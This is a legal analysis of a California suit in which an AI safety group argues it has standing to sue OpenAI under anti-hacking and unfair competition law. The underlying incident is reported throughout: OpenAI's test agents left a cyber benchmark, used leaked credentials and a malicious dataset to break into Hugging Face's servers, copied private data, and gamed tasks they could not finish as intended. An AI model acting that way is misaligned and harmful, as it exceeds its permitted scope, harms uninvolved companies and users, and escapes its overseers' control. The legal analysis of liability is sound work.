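The lock case concerned how much economic harm a plaintiff must show to sue. James Benson sued the lock maker Kwikset in 2000 for putting "Made in U.S.A." on locks that contained Taiwanese screws or pins or were partly assembled in Mexico. He won at trial, but voters passed Proposition 64 while the case was on appeal, so he and three other buyers then had to show a loss. The Court of Appeal held that they had none, because they had received locks for their money and did not claim that the locks were overpriced or defective.

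Justice Werdegar (2011), in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court*, rejected that reasoning. Buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost the money they spent. More generally, a plaintiff must show an economic injury caused by the unfair practice. Werdegar's examples of economic injury, which were not meant to be exhaustive, include having to enter into a transaction, at some cost, that would otherwise have been unnecessary. Organizations that claim injury from diverting staff rely on that example.

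The loss can be very small. Werdegar accepted any nontrivial amount, citing an opinion that Samuel Alito wrote as a federal appeals court judge.

Causation was fairly simple in the lock case because the buyers had relied on a false label. The court did not decide what "as a result of" requires when nobody deceived the plaintiff, as in LASST's case.

### The medical association's case against Aetna

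The court later held unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Evans, that an organization's staff time can count as lost money, within limits (*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, 2023).

The California Medical Association has represented the state's doctors since 1856 and has more than 37,000 members. In 2009 the health insurer Aetna began a policy meant to reduce how often doctors in its network referred patients to providers outside it. Doctors who kept making these referrals after a warning risked removal from the network. The association heard about the policy from its members in 2010 and thought it interfered with doctors' medical judgment.

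The association's general counsel estimated that staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. They investigated it to advise doctors and the public, wrote a three-page guide for doctors facing termination, dealt with Aetna on behalf of affected members, and asked two state regulators to act. At least some of that time would otherwise have gone to other work for members. In July 2012 the association sued under the UCL for an injunction.

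Two lower courts ruled that the association had no standing. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the staff had only done what the association exists to do, and that if this were enough for standing, any group could sue by pointing to its work for its members, even though Proposition 64 had ended suits based on members' injuries.

Evans answered that the Court of Appeal had confused the doctors' injuries with the association's own. An organization's staff time is limited. When salaried employees move to a new project, the organization may pay no more than before, but it loses the other work they would have done, which has economic value. In the lock case's terms, the association had entered into a costly transaction that Aetna's policy made necessary.

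Aetna also argued that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to oppose the policy. Evans doubted that the UCL requires the stricter test of causation used in negligence cases, but found that the association would pass it anyway. Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors would complain to the state's most prominent medical association, and that the association would try to help them.

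Under the ruling, the organization must have a "bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatens, and it must have spent the resources in response to that threat. Money or time spent on the UCL suit itself, or on preparing for it, does not count. Evans accepted the reasoning of an earlier case, *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), in which a bail agency had paid to investigate an unlicensed rival. The agency lost on standing because it had done so to gather evidence for its lawsuit.

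The US Chamber of Commerce, which supported Aetna, warned that lawyers would exploit the ruling. It gave the example of a lawyer who wants to sue travel agencies over missing license details. The lawyer sets up a group for transparency in the travel industry, hires one employee, and after a few weeks "diverts" that person to writing letters to the agencies. Evans thought such a group might well struggle to prove it had a sincere mission apart from its lawsuits.

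The association won this ruling before it had proved its loss. Aetna had obtained summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial only when no important fact is in real dispute. The Supreme Court held that the association had enough evidence to go to trial. Attorney General Bonta filed a brief supporting the association. He would find it awkward to oppose the same theory now, though his own suit does not depend on that theory.

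### Are LASST's hours a loss?

"Dozens of hours" presumably means fewer than 100, so LASST is claiming well under half of what the medical association claimed. The difference matters little in law. At an illustrative $75 an hour, 40 hours would come to $3,000, far more than the price of a few locks. LASST also seems to be much smaller than the medical association, so each hour probably takes a larger share of its capacity.

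LASST has to show that it gave something up. If its staff had free time, or had already set the hours aside for AI incidents, they may not have diverted anything. The reported allegation refers only to "other projects". LASST could strengthen it by naming specific work, such as a brief it delayed or a public records request it never filed.

The medical association did not have detailed records. One of its representatives testified that it was still working out what its response had cost, but Evans accepted the general counsel's later estimate as evidence. A sworn estimate from Whitmer might therefore get LASST to trial. At trial, OpenAI could question Whitmer about the estimate, and timesheets or calendars would be much more convincing than the estimate alone.

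A donor's help would not necessarily defeat the claim. In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that pharmacies lost money when they paid drug makers' inflated prices, even though they could pass the cost on to customers. By the same logic, LASST could argue that it suffered a loss when its staff changed tasks, even if a grant later covered the expense. OpenAI would have a better argument if a donor had paid for the briefings in advance, because LASST might have diverted no resources from its other work.

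### Did the hack threaten LASST's mission?

LASST's earlier work easily shows that it had an AI safety mission before the hack, which makes it very different from the Chamber of Commerce's hypothetical travel group. A LASST fundraising page, which seems to date from 2025 because it treats OpenAI's restructuring as unfinished, describes the group's main aim as reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. LASST reports that it investigated the corporate filings of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. It also helped write a brief that Encode, another advocacy group, filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

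OpenAI has more room to argue that the hack did not threaten this mission. The break-in did not stop LASST from publishing, lobbying or filing briefs, and it even gave the group a vivid example to use. Evans quoted a federal ruling that an organization cannot create an injury by choosing to fix "a problem that otherwise would not affect the organization at all". OpenAI will probably rely heavily on that ruling.

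LASST can reply that Aetna made much the same argument and lost. Aetna's policy applied to doctors and did not restrict the association itself. The court found it enough that the association saw the policy as a threat to its goals, which included protecting public health. An AI company whose agents break into other people's computers is at least as plausible a threat to the goals of a group that exists to make AI safer.

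However, the link between the practice and the spending is looser in LASST's case. The medical association heard from doctors whom Aetna had threatened and helped them. LASST has no comparable tie to Hugging Face, and no report suggests that Hugging Face asked it for help. A judge who applied the stricter test of causation would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen LASST's response. Foreseeability should not be too hard to establish, because any AI company should expect AI safety groups to react when its agents hack someone, and OpenAI already knew LASST from the fight over its restructuring.

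### Are briefings a cost or ordinary work?

Explaining AI risks to regulators and the public is close to what LASST normally does. OpenAI can therefore argue that the briefings were no real loss to LASST, since its staff were doing the work that its donors fund.

This argument should fail as a complete defense in a California court, because it is essentially the Court of Appeal's reasoning, which the Supreme Court rejected. The rule would make little sense if ordinary work didn't count, since an organization responding to a threat to its mission will usually do the kind of work it always does, and LASST's ordinary work can still take staff away from other work.

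OpenAI could make a narrower argument that the Supreme Court left open. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that an organization lacks standing when the practice it opposes affects only its "pure issue-advocacy", meaning its efforts to influence policy. The same court later doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between advocacy and other activities. The court in Evans did not choose between these views, because the medical association also provided services to its members.

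LASST is much closer to a pure advocacy group. Its best precedent is probably *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), a California Court of Appeal decision that Evans discussed with approval. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had campaigned for the state's ban on selling foie gras. When it learned that a Napa restaurant was still serving the dish, it hired an investigator to eat there, and its staff spent months trying to persuade the local authorities to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal accepted this work as an economic injury. LASST's three briefings to regulators about OpenAI were similar work, but a much smaller effort.

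The content of the briefings also matters, because the court in the foie gras case asked whether the organization had spent its resources to counteract the effects of the misconduct. In its guide, the medical association told doctors how to protect themselves, and in its letter it asked regulators to intervene. If LASST urged regulators to restrict how OpenAI tests its agents, or told other groups how to guard against intrusions, it was trying to counteract the practice. A general talk about what the hack means for AI policy would be weaker evidence of that.

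The timing of the break-in could be a problem for LASST's standing. The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face by July 13, before LASST could have known about the break-in, so LASST could not have been helping to stop it. LASST therefore needs the court to see the business practice as OpenAI's continuing way of testing agents. That fits the injunction LASST wants, but it also makes standing depend on LASST's claim that the practice is still going on.

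LASST does provide one direct service. According to AIWI, LASST's attorneys give free, confidential legal advice to people who report AI safety problems. If LASST diverted hours from that work to respond to the hack, it could argue that OpenAI's conduct had reduced the help available to whistleblowers. That argument would make LASST look more like the medical association.

### Were the hours separate from the lawsuit?

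This is probably LASST's weakest point. The medical association worked against Aetna's policy for about two years before suing. LASST sued on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the hack on July 21. Much of the complaint comes from reports that OpenAI and METR published on August 26, less than five weeks before LASST sued. The same staff may have been studying those reports for the briefings and the complaint at the same time.

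LASST's description of its own work could weaken its claim that it has the right to sue. On its fundraising page, LASST says it is "always doing fact research designed to support legal interventions". It also says that it follows court decisions partly to use new precedents in its own litigation. OpenAI could quote these statements to argue that LASST, like the bail agency in *Two Jinn*, investigates incidents in order to sue over them.

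But LASST does not have to show that all of its hours went to work separate from the suit. Evans found it sufficient that "some or all" of the medical association's work was independent of its litigation. A single briefing that took a day to prepare could be enough if LASST gave it for reasons other than the suit and put off other work to do so.

Whitmer's remark that LASST acted because Hugging Face was not doing so may also help. It suggests that LASST first waited to see whether Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, would sue, and the briefings could have happened then. A briefing given after LASST had decided to sue would be harder to defend, especially if it set out the legal case against OpenAI.

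Litigation costs don't count toward standing because any plaintiff could otherwise create standing by preparing to sue. LASST might argue that a legal advocacy group should not be penalized for suing quickly, but such a group could also create standing this way.

### Why OpenAI might prefer federal law

LASST would have much more trouble under the rule that now applies in federal courts. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said the decisions had injured them by forcing them to carry out studies, petition the agency and educate the public at the expense of their other priorities.

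In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the defendant's conduct. LASST's briefings closely fit that description.

The associations had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the source of the idea that diverted resources can be an injury. In that case, a fair housing group ran a counseling service for home seekers, and a landlord lied to its Black employee about which apartments were available. Kavanaugh explained that the lies directly interfered with the group's core activities, much as a manufacturer would interfere with a shop's business by selling it defective goods. He called the case unusual and refused to extend it. OpenAI's agents did not interfere with LASST's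 work in any such direct way.

This ruling does not bind California's courts, which set their own standing rules, but it could influence them. In 2023 Evans relied on *Havens* and on the many federal decisions that read it broadly. Kavanaugh read it narrowly a year later, so OpenAI can argue that Evans's decision partly depended on a view of federal law that the US Supreme Court rejected. The ruling could also matter because Proposition 64's stated purpose is to stop suits in which no client has been injured under the standards of the US Constitution.

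A San Francisco trial judge could not accept that argument, because California's lower courts must follow the state Supreme Court's decisions until that court overrules them. OpenAI would make the argument mainly for a later appeal. LASST could respond that Evans based the conclusion about staff time first on California cases and cited federal cases only for further support. It could add that voters in 2004 adopted what Werdegar called the "established federal meaning" of injury, and that several federal appeals courts had by then long accepted claims based on diverted resources.

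### Could OpenAI move the case?

Because the lawsuit makes only state-law claims, OpenAI could seek removal (a transfer to federal court) only through diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. Federal law treats a corporation as a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office, so OpenAI Group PBC is a citizen of Delaware and California. If LASST is also incorporated in Delaware, as many nonprofits are, both sides are citizens of Delaware and diversity jurisdiction does not apply.

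Even with diversity, OpenAI would face the forum-defendant rule, which bars home-state defendants from removing a diversity case to federal court. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1441(b)(2), the rule applies when any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the suit was filed. Diversity jurisdiction is meant to protect outsiders from local bias, and a San Francisco company sued in San Francisco does not need that protection.

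Because the rule covers only defendants who have been "served", some federal courts let a home-state defendant remove a case before the plaintiff has formally delivered the complaint. Other courts regard this as an abuse of the rule. If LASST met its 60-day deadline, it served OpenAI by November 28. Press coverage up to December 5 mentions no removal. LASST could also lose the rule's protection by failing to object within 30 days of removal, which California's federal courts treat as a waiver.

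Removing the case to federal court would not help OpenAI much anyway. If a federal judge found that LASST lacked standing under the US Constitution, the judge would have to send the case back to state court because the federal court would have no power to hear it. OpenAI would also have to argue that LASST did have standing, since the party that removes a case must show that the federal court can hear it.

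A claim under federal anti-hacking law would allow OpenAI to move the case to federal court, because the forum-defendant rule does not apply to federal claims. LASST therefore has good reason to rely only on California law.

### Which facts would decide it

OpenAI's strongest argument is that LASST was doing its ordinary work. LASST exists to influence how society governs AI, and it responded to a prominent AI incident by speaking about it three times and suing within ten weeks. If that counts as losing money, almost any policy group could sue any AI company after holding a few briefings, and Proposition 64 would barely restrict suits by organizations. The 2023 decision involved a 150-year-old professional body whose members had asked for help, and a court could reasonably decline to extend it to LASST.

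LASST's best response is to insist on the test the court announced, which does not require members, a minimum number of hours or any business dealings with the defendant. Evans rejected Aetna's claim that business dealings were necessary, even though Werdegar had mentioned them when describing the purpose of Proposition 64. LASST had a real mission, saw a threat to it, and took staff off other work to respond. The injunction would mostly benefit other people, but the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff with standing of its own can ask for an order that mainly protects the public.

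LASST should have the advantage on a demurrer, because the judge must assume that its staff left other projects to give the briefings. A judge who found the allegations too thin would normally let LASST add detail. LASST faces a greater risk later, when OpenAI can demand documents and question its staff under oath.

The most important date is when LASST began planning the lawsuit. Its agreement with Gerstein Harrow and the first draft of the complaint would help establish that date, and even if their contents are privileged, OpenAI could ask when they were written. Briefings given before that date would probably count. If all three came after it, LASST would have to prove that they served some purpose other than the suit. The slides, invitations and notes from each briefing would show its purpose, and work plans from before July would show what work the staff had put aside.

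LASST could also try to add a plaintiff with a more obvious loss, such as the owner of one of the outside accounts that the agents used. The court in the lock case let Benson add three other buyers, but he had sued before the voters changed the rules. LASST knew the rules when it filed, so a judge might be less willing to allow this.

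## How the anti-hacking claim works

Standing would only let LASST bring a UCL claim. To win on the unlawful prong, LASST also has to show that OpenAI broke another law. It relies most on the CDAFA.

### Why LASST needs the Unfair Competition Law

The CDAFA, California Penal Code *Section 502* (2024), lists 14 offenses. Under subdivision (e)(1), the "owner or lessee" of a computer, network, program or data can sue over any of them after suffering damage or loss. That covers Hugging Face and probably the users whose private files the agents copied, because owning the data is enough. These plaintiffs could recover the cost of checking whether the agents had altered anything, and could ask for an injunction and attorneys' fees. For a willful violation, a court could add punitive damages if the plaintiffs proved malice, fraud or oppression by clear and convincing evidence.

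As an outsider, LASST has to sue under the UCL. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and treats them as unlawful practices in their own right. LASST is therefore enforcing the UCL, and it uses the CDAFA only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. It must still prove every element of a CDAFA offense, but because the suit is civil, it has to show only that each element is more likely true than not.

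In *Stop Youth Addiction*, Lucky Stores argued that the legislature had left public officials to enforce the ban on selling cigarettes to minors, and that a private company should not be able to enforce it by relabeling its claim. The court rejected that argument because the UCL itself supplied the right to sue. OpenAI will probably raise the same objection.

Proposition 64 changed who can use this method, but the court held in *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's* (2006) that it left the rules on business conduct as they were. A company like the one that sued Lucky Stores would now have to show that it lost money because of the illegal cigarette sales, which it probably couldn't do.

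The court confirmed in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that borrowing was still allowed after the change. Customers claimed that the bank had raised fees without the notices that the federal Truth in Savings Act requires. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that act, and the bank argued that they were trying to revive that right through the UCL. The court disagreed, because Congress had removed a federal remedy but left states free to apply their own consistent laws.

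### Does this evade the legislature's limit?

OpenAI has a better version of the objection than Lucky Stores did. In the CDAFA, the legislature chose owners and lessees as the private plaintiffs who could sue. That choice means little if losing a few staff hours is enough to let any group sue in their place. A hacked company may also have good reasons to keep the matter out of court, and an outsider's suit takes that decision away from it.

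Under *Cel-Tech*, however, another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. The Insurance Code does bar some UCL claims. The California Supreme Court held in 1988 that private parties cannot sue insurers under the code's rules on unfair claims handling, and plaintiffs cannot bring the same claim under the UCL instead.

Section 502 has no similar bar. Subdivision (e)(1) begins "In addition to any other civil remedy available". OpenAI could argue that this phrase preserves other remedies only for owners and lessees, since they are the subject of the sentence. Even then, the legislature would only have failed to mention anyone else, and under *Rose* the lack of a private right to sue does not block a UCL claim. LASST also cannot get the damages that the legislature reserved for owners and lessees.

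A trial court has to follow these decisions, so the objection should fail there. It could help OpenAI more in the dispute over standing. Voters chose standing as the main limit on outsiders' suits, and a judge who is uneasy about LASST enforcing a law written for hacking victims may apply that limit more strictly.

OpenAI might also argue that an internal research test is not a business practice. This argument is weak because the UCL covers a single business "act" as well as a practice, and testing models is part of how OpenAI develops its products, even when the model is a prototype it never planned to release.

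### Accessing a computer or causing access

LASST's most important allegation falls under subdivision (c)(7), which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer, computer system or network. The elements of the offense are access, lack of permission, and knowledge.

Subdivision (b)(1) defines access broadly to include gaining entry to a computer's processing or memory, instructing the computer, communicating with it, or causing it to produce output. OpenAI has admitted that its agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which easily meets this definition.

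LASST will find it harder to show that OpenAI, and not just its agents, is responsible for the access. Only a "person" can commit the offense. The Penal Code defines "person" to include a corporation, but no court has extended the term to software. Lotz reports that LASST accuses the agents themselves of "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face, but that allegation cannot establish a violation unless LASST also connects their conduct to OpenAI.

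The words "causes to be accessed" offer a way to do that. According to Lotz, LASST traces the violation to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. This is persuasive as an account of cause and effect, because OpenAI launched the agents on its own computers and gave them their goal, and the impossible tasks gave many of them a reason to cheat. OpenAI can argue that the agents' choice to leave the test broke the chain of causation, but AB 316 may rule out that argument.

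OpenAI could also invoke subdivision (h)(1), which exempts acts that a person commits "within the scope of lawful employment", and argue that its researchers were doing their jobs. But the exemption covers only acts that are "reasonably necessary" to a work assignment, and nobody needed to enter Hugging Face's servers to run ExploitGym. If the exemption covered any intrusion committed at work, companies could pay staff to hack their competitors.

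A first violation that causes no injury carries a criminal fine of up to $1,000. If the victim has to spend more than $5,000 checking its systems, the maximum penalty rises to three years in custody. These penalties do not apply in LASST's suit, where even a minor violation would satisfy the unlawful prong.

### Taking or using data

Subdivision (c)(2) makes it an offense to knowingly access a computer and, without permission, take, copy or use data from it. The definition of data in subdivision (b)(8) covers almost any information, including software and instructions, whether stored or in transit.

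OpenAI's admissions closely match this offense. Downloading the four private code repositories and copying the CyberGym file both count as taking data. The file is the clearest example because the agents brought it back to OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the file never reached the company, even if no employee wanted it or knew it was there.

However, subdivision (c)(2) does not contain the phrase "causes to be accessed". Read literally, it applies only if OpenAI itself accessed the servers. LASST may be able to meet that requirement through subdivision (j), under which a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another "is deemed to have personally accessed" it in both. If the servers were outside California, OpenAI's computers reached them from another jurisdiction.

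OpenAI could reply that the legislature wrote subdivision (j) to settle where a plaintiff or prosecutor can bring a case, not who committed the offense. The subdivision also refers to actions "under this section", but LASST is suing under the UCL. A judge could reasonably accept either reading. LASST needs only one violation, so it can avoid the problem by relying on subdivision (c)(7).

Press accounts of the complaint do not mention subdivision (c)(4), which forbids adding to or altering data without permission. The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, so LASST could probably add a claim under it if a judge asked LASST to strengthen its complaint. That claim would face the same gap in the wording.

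### Introducing a "computer contaminant"

Subdivision (c)(8) forbids knowingly introducing a computer contaminant into any computer. Under subdivision (b)(12), a contaminant is a set of instructions designed to "modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information within a computer" without the permission of the information's owner. Viruses and worms are examples, but a contaminant does not have to copy itself.

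The best candidate is the malicious dataset that an agent uploaded on July 11. KQED described it as a way to get into Hugging Face's software and run code. The dataset made the company's servers disclose confidential information, which seems to fit transmitting information without the owner's permission. OpenAI could object that a dataset is data, not instructions. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what was in the file and how the servers processed it, so both sides would probably need expert witnesses.

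Federal judge Lucy Koh read this offense fairly narrowly in a 2011 case about iPhone apps that collected personal data. She thought the legislature had aimed it at viruses, worms and other malicious software that takes over a computer's normal operation. The dataset might still qualify, because an agent built it to make Hugging Face's servers do something they were not supposed to do. The program that agents later started on one of the company's machines might also qualify.

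The agents themselves don't fit the definition well. As far as the published reports show, OpenAI's models ran elsewhere and sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, so nobody introduced the models into those servers.

### What "without permission" means

The legislature did not define "permission." Most of the leading cases were harder to decide than this one because the defendants had some right to use the system.

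In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a company called Power ran a site that let people view several social networks in one place. Users gave Power their Facebook passwords so that it could log in for them. In 2010 the trial judge held that breaking a website's terms of use did not violate section 502 unless Power had also got past a technical barrier. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a website could create new crimes by rewriting its terms.

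The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, took a different approach in 2016. It held that the users' consent gave Power at least arguable permission at first, but that Power lost it when Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn that person away even though the friend agreed.

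*United States v. Christensen* (2015) arose from the prosecution of Anthony Pellicano, a Hollywood private investigator who paid a police officer with a valid password to look people up in confidential databases. The Ninth Circuit threw out convictions under the federal hacking law because it read that law as not covering the misuse of information by someone entitled to log in. It upheld other convictions that depended on section 502, explaining that someone with permission to access data can still violate subdivision (c)(2) by taking or using the data without permission.

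The same court set a limit in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), holding that using a prohibited method to take data does not violate section 502 if the taking itself is permitted. Rimini had permission to download Oracle's support files for its clients but used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited.

These cases do little to help OpenAI. According to the complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to request access to private datasets. Power's users had at least handed over their passwords willingly, while there is no sign that the owners of the leaked credentials agreed to their use.

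The credentials, though, gave access only to ordinary user accounts. The malicious dataset matters more because the agents used it to reach the internal servers. Hugging Face invites people to upload datasets, and OpenAI was already a customer, so OpenAI could argue that it had permission to use the upload feature. That permission would not extend to running commands on Hugging Face's servers or copying its private code. The agents overcame technical barriers, which meets even the narrow test from 2010, and under *Christensen*, being a customer did not allow OpenAI to take private data.

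OpenAI would do better to contest individual items. Any download of material that Hugging Face had made public was probably lawful. But LASST does not need to win on every item, and the four private repositories should be enough to prove that the agents lacked permission. What OpenAI's staff knew is a separate issue.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The lack of permission would matter less if OpenAI could show that it did not access Hugging Face. OpenAI's best precedent for that argument is a dispute over online shopping.

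The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Amazon alleged that Comet accessed Amazon.com without authorization, violating both the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the CDAFA. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising.

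On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures* because Amazon, like the plaintiff in that case, had sent a letter telling the company to stop. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She also ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

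On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It held that under both laws the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind that conclusion. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. When the shopper asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel decided that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

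The panel treated the assistant as a tool, not a person. It accepted that the meaning of access may be broader under California law than under federal law. But it read subdivision (c)(7) as applying only to a person who causes unauthorized access, and concluded that Amazon's two claims "rise and fall together".

After a Ninth Circuit panel sent the case back to the trial court, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Under the usual 90-day deadline, Amazon has until around December 9 to ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

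WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on AI agents under the federal hacking law, so the decision carries some weight. But the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the panel ruled on the facts presented. California's state courts also do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

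### An agent sent to a site and an agent that left a test

Under the Perplexity ruling, a company does not access every website its agents visit merely because it built them, and this point clearly helps OpenAI. Perplexity built Comet's assistant and sent it instructions throughout each shopping trip, but the panel still found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon. In the complaint, LASST calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. After this ruling, LASST needs to rely mainly on OpenAI's role as deployer.

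That should be possible, because the ruling depended on the user being separate from Perplexity. OpenAI's test had no outside customer. OpenAI chose the tasks, launched the agents and supplied the computers they started from. If an agent is a tool and the person using it does the accessing, that person is most obviously OpenAI. One agent cited the limits of a "user" in its reasoning, and that user was in effect OpenAI.

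The cases also differ on permission. Comet's users had their own Amazon accounts and wanted the assistant to use them. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel focused on who had accessed Amazon, not on whether Perplexity had authorization. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the leaked credentials had given the agents permission.

OpenAI's best reply is that it did not choose Hugging Face, whereas a shopper who sends Comet to Amazon has chosen Amazon. OpenAI gave each agent a specific target, and the agents went somewhere else. The panel also noted that Comet's assistant could not operate wholly independently, while OpenAI's agents worked for days without a person directing them. On this view, OpenAI was not using the agents as a tool to enter Hugging Face, because they were no longer doing what it had asked.

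The phrase "causes to be accessed" could matter here. The federal access offense that Amazon relied on does not contain it, and the panel had little reason to explore its limits because Comet's assistant was doing what the shopper wanted. In ordinary English, people can cause something without choosing it. A driver who parks on a hill and leaves the handbrake off causes the resulting crash, even though nobody was steering. A California judge could accept that OpenAI caused the access in this sense without disagreeing with the panel about who "accesses" a website.

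The same comparison exposes a weakness in LASST's case, since a driver who forgets the handbrake is careless but does not knowingly cause a crash. Schneier asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm, since that was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The worm was a program that a graduate student released in 1988, and it spread across the early internet. One difference is that the student released it onto the internet on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. OpenAI could still have caused the break-in, but this difference makes it harder for LASST to prove that OpenAI did so knowingly.

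## Whether OpenAI can answer that the AI acted on its own

OpenAI's staff gave each agent one target to attack, but the agents chose Hugging Face on their own. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent decision came between its conduct and the harm, so OpenAI has a reason to argue that the agents made such a decision.

LASST tries to block this defense with Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a California law that bars anyone who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, concludes that OpenAI "is thus responsible". That goes further than the law does, because AB 316 removes only one defense and LASST still has to prove its claim.

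### How AB 316 became law

Maggy Krell, a Democrat who represents Sacramento in the State Assembly, introduced the bill in January 2025. She was mainly worried about children, and when the governor signed the bill on October 13, she pointed to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The two sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want families to wait decades for courts to decide who is responsible for an autonomous AI.

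The legislature acted before the defense had caused much trouble. In the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), staff called the bill "largely preemptive" and noted that no court had tested the defense. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a lawyers' commentary, says some AI developers have tried to use the defense, but the main example in the legislative record is an airline.

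The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

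Legislators had considered something similar to an AI agent breaking out of a test and hacking another company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that May, discusses agents that can carry out cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. It also describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing, because this earned more points than finishing the race. OpenAI's agents were likewise trying to get a good score without doing the task. California judges often consult committee analyses when a law's wording is unclear, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the legislature never had rogue agents in mind.

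The technology industry opposed the bill. TechNet, a network of technology executives, warned that it could create strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that legislators were ruling out defenses before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower objection. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence of how an AI had behaved, even if it helped to show what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or who else was at fault. The Senate responded on September 2 with amendments that clarified which defenses and evidence the bill did not affect, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the Assembly then approved the final version 78 to 0.

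The law took effect on January 1, 2026, six months before the break-in, so OpenAI cannot object that LASST is applying it retroactively. It had been in force for less than nine months when LASST sued, and a judge will have little case law to follow.

### What OpenAI may still argue

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The version of *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that Krell introduced left out "modified". The section does not require the defendant to have released the AI to the public, so OpenAI's research prototype counts.

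The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation could say that it controls OpenAI Group PBC but did not itself develop or use the agents. If that is true, AB 316 would not apply to it, and LASST would also have more trouble explaining what the Foundation did wrong.

A defendant covered by the section may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It may still raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that other people or organizations were partly at fault.

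The statute's wording is a little awkward because causation and foreseeability are usually part of what the plaintiff has to prove. An affirmative defense is a reason for the defendant to win even if the plaintiff proves its claim, such as a missed deadline for suing. Still, the legislature clearly wanted defendants to be able to contest causation and foreseeability.

It is less clear how a judge should separate the evidence OpenAI may offer about foreseeability from the barred defense that the AI acted on its own. To show that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, OpenAI would have to discuss what the agents decided to do and why it was surprising. Assembly staff wrote that defendants might argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the bill's final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

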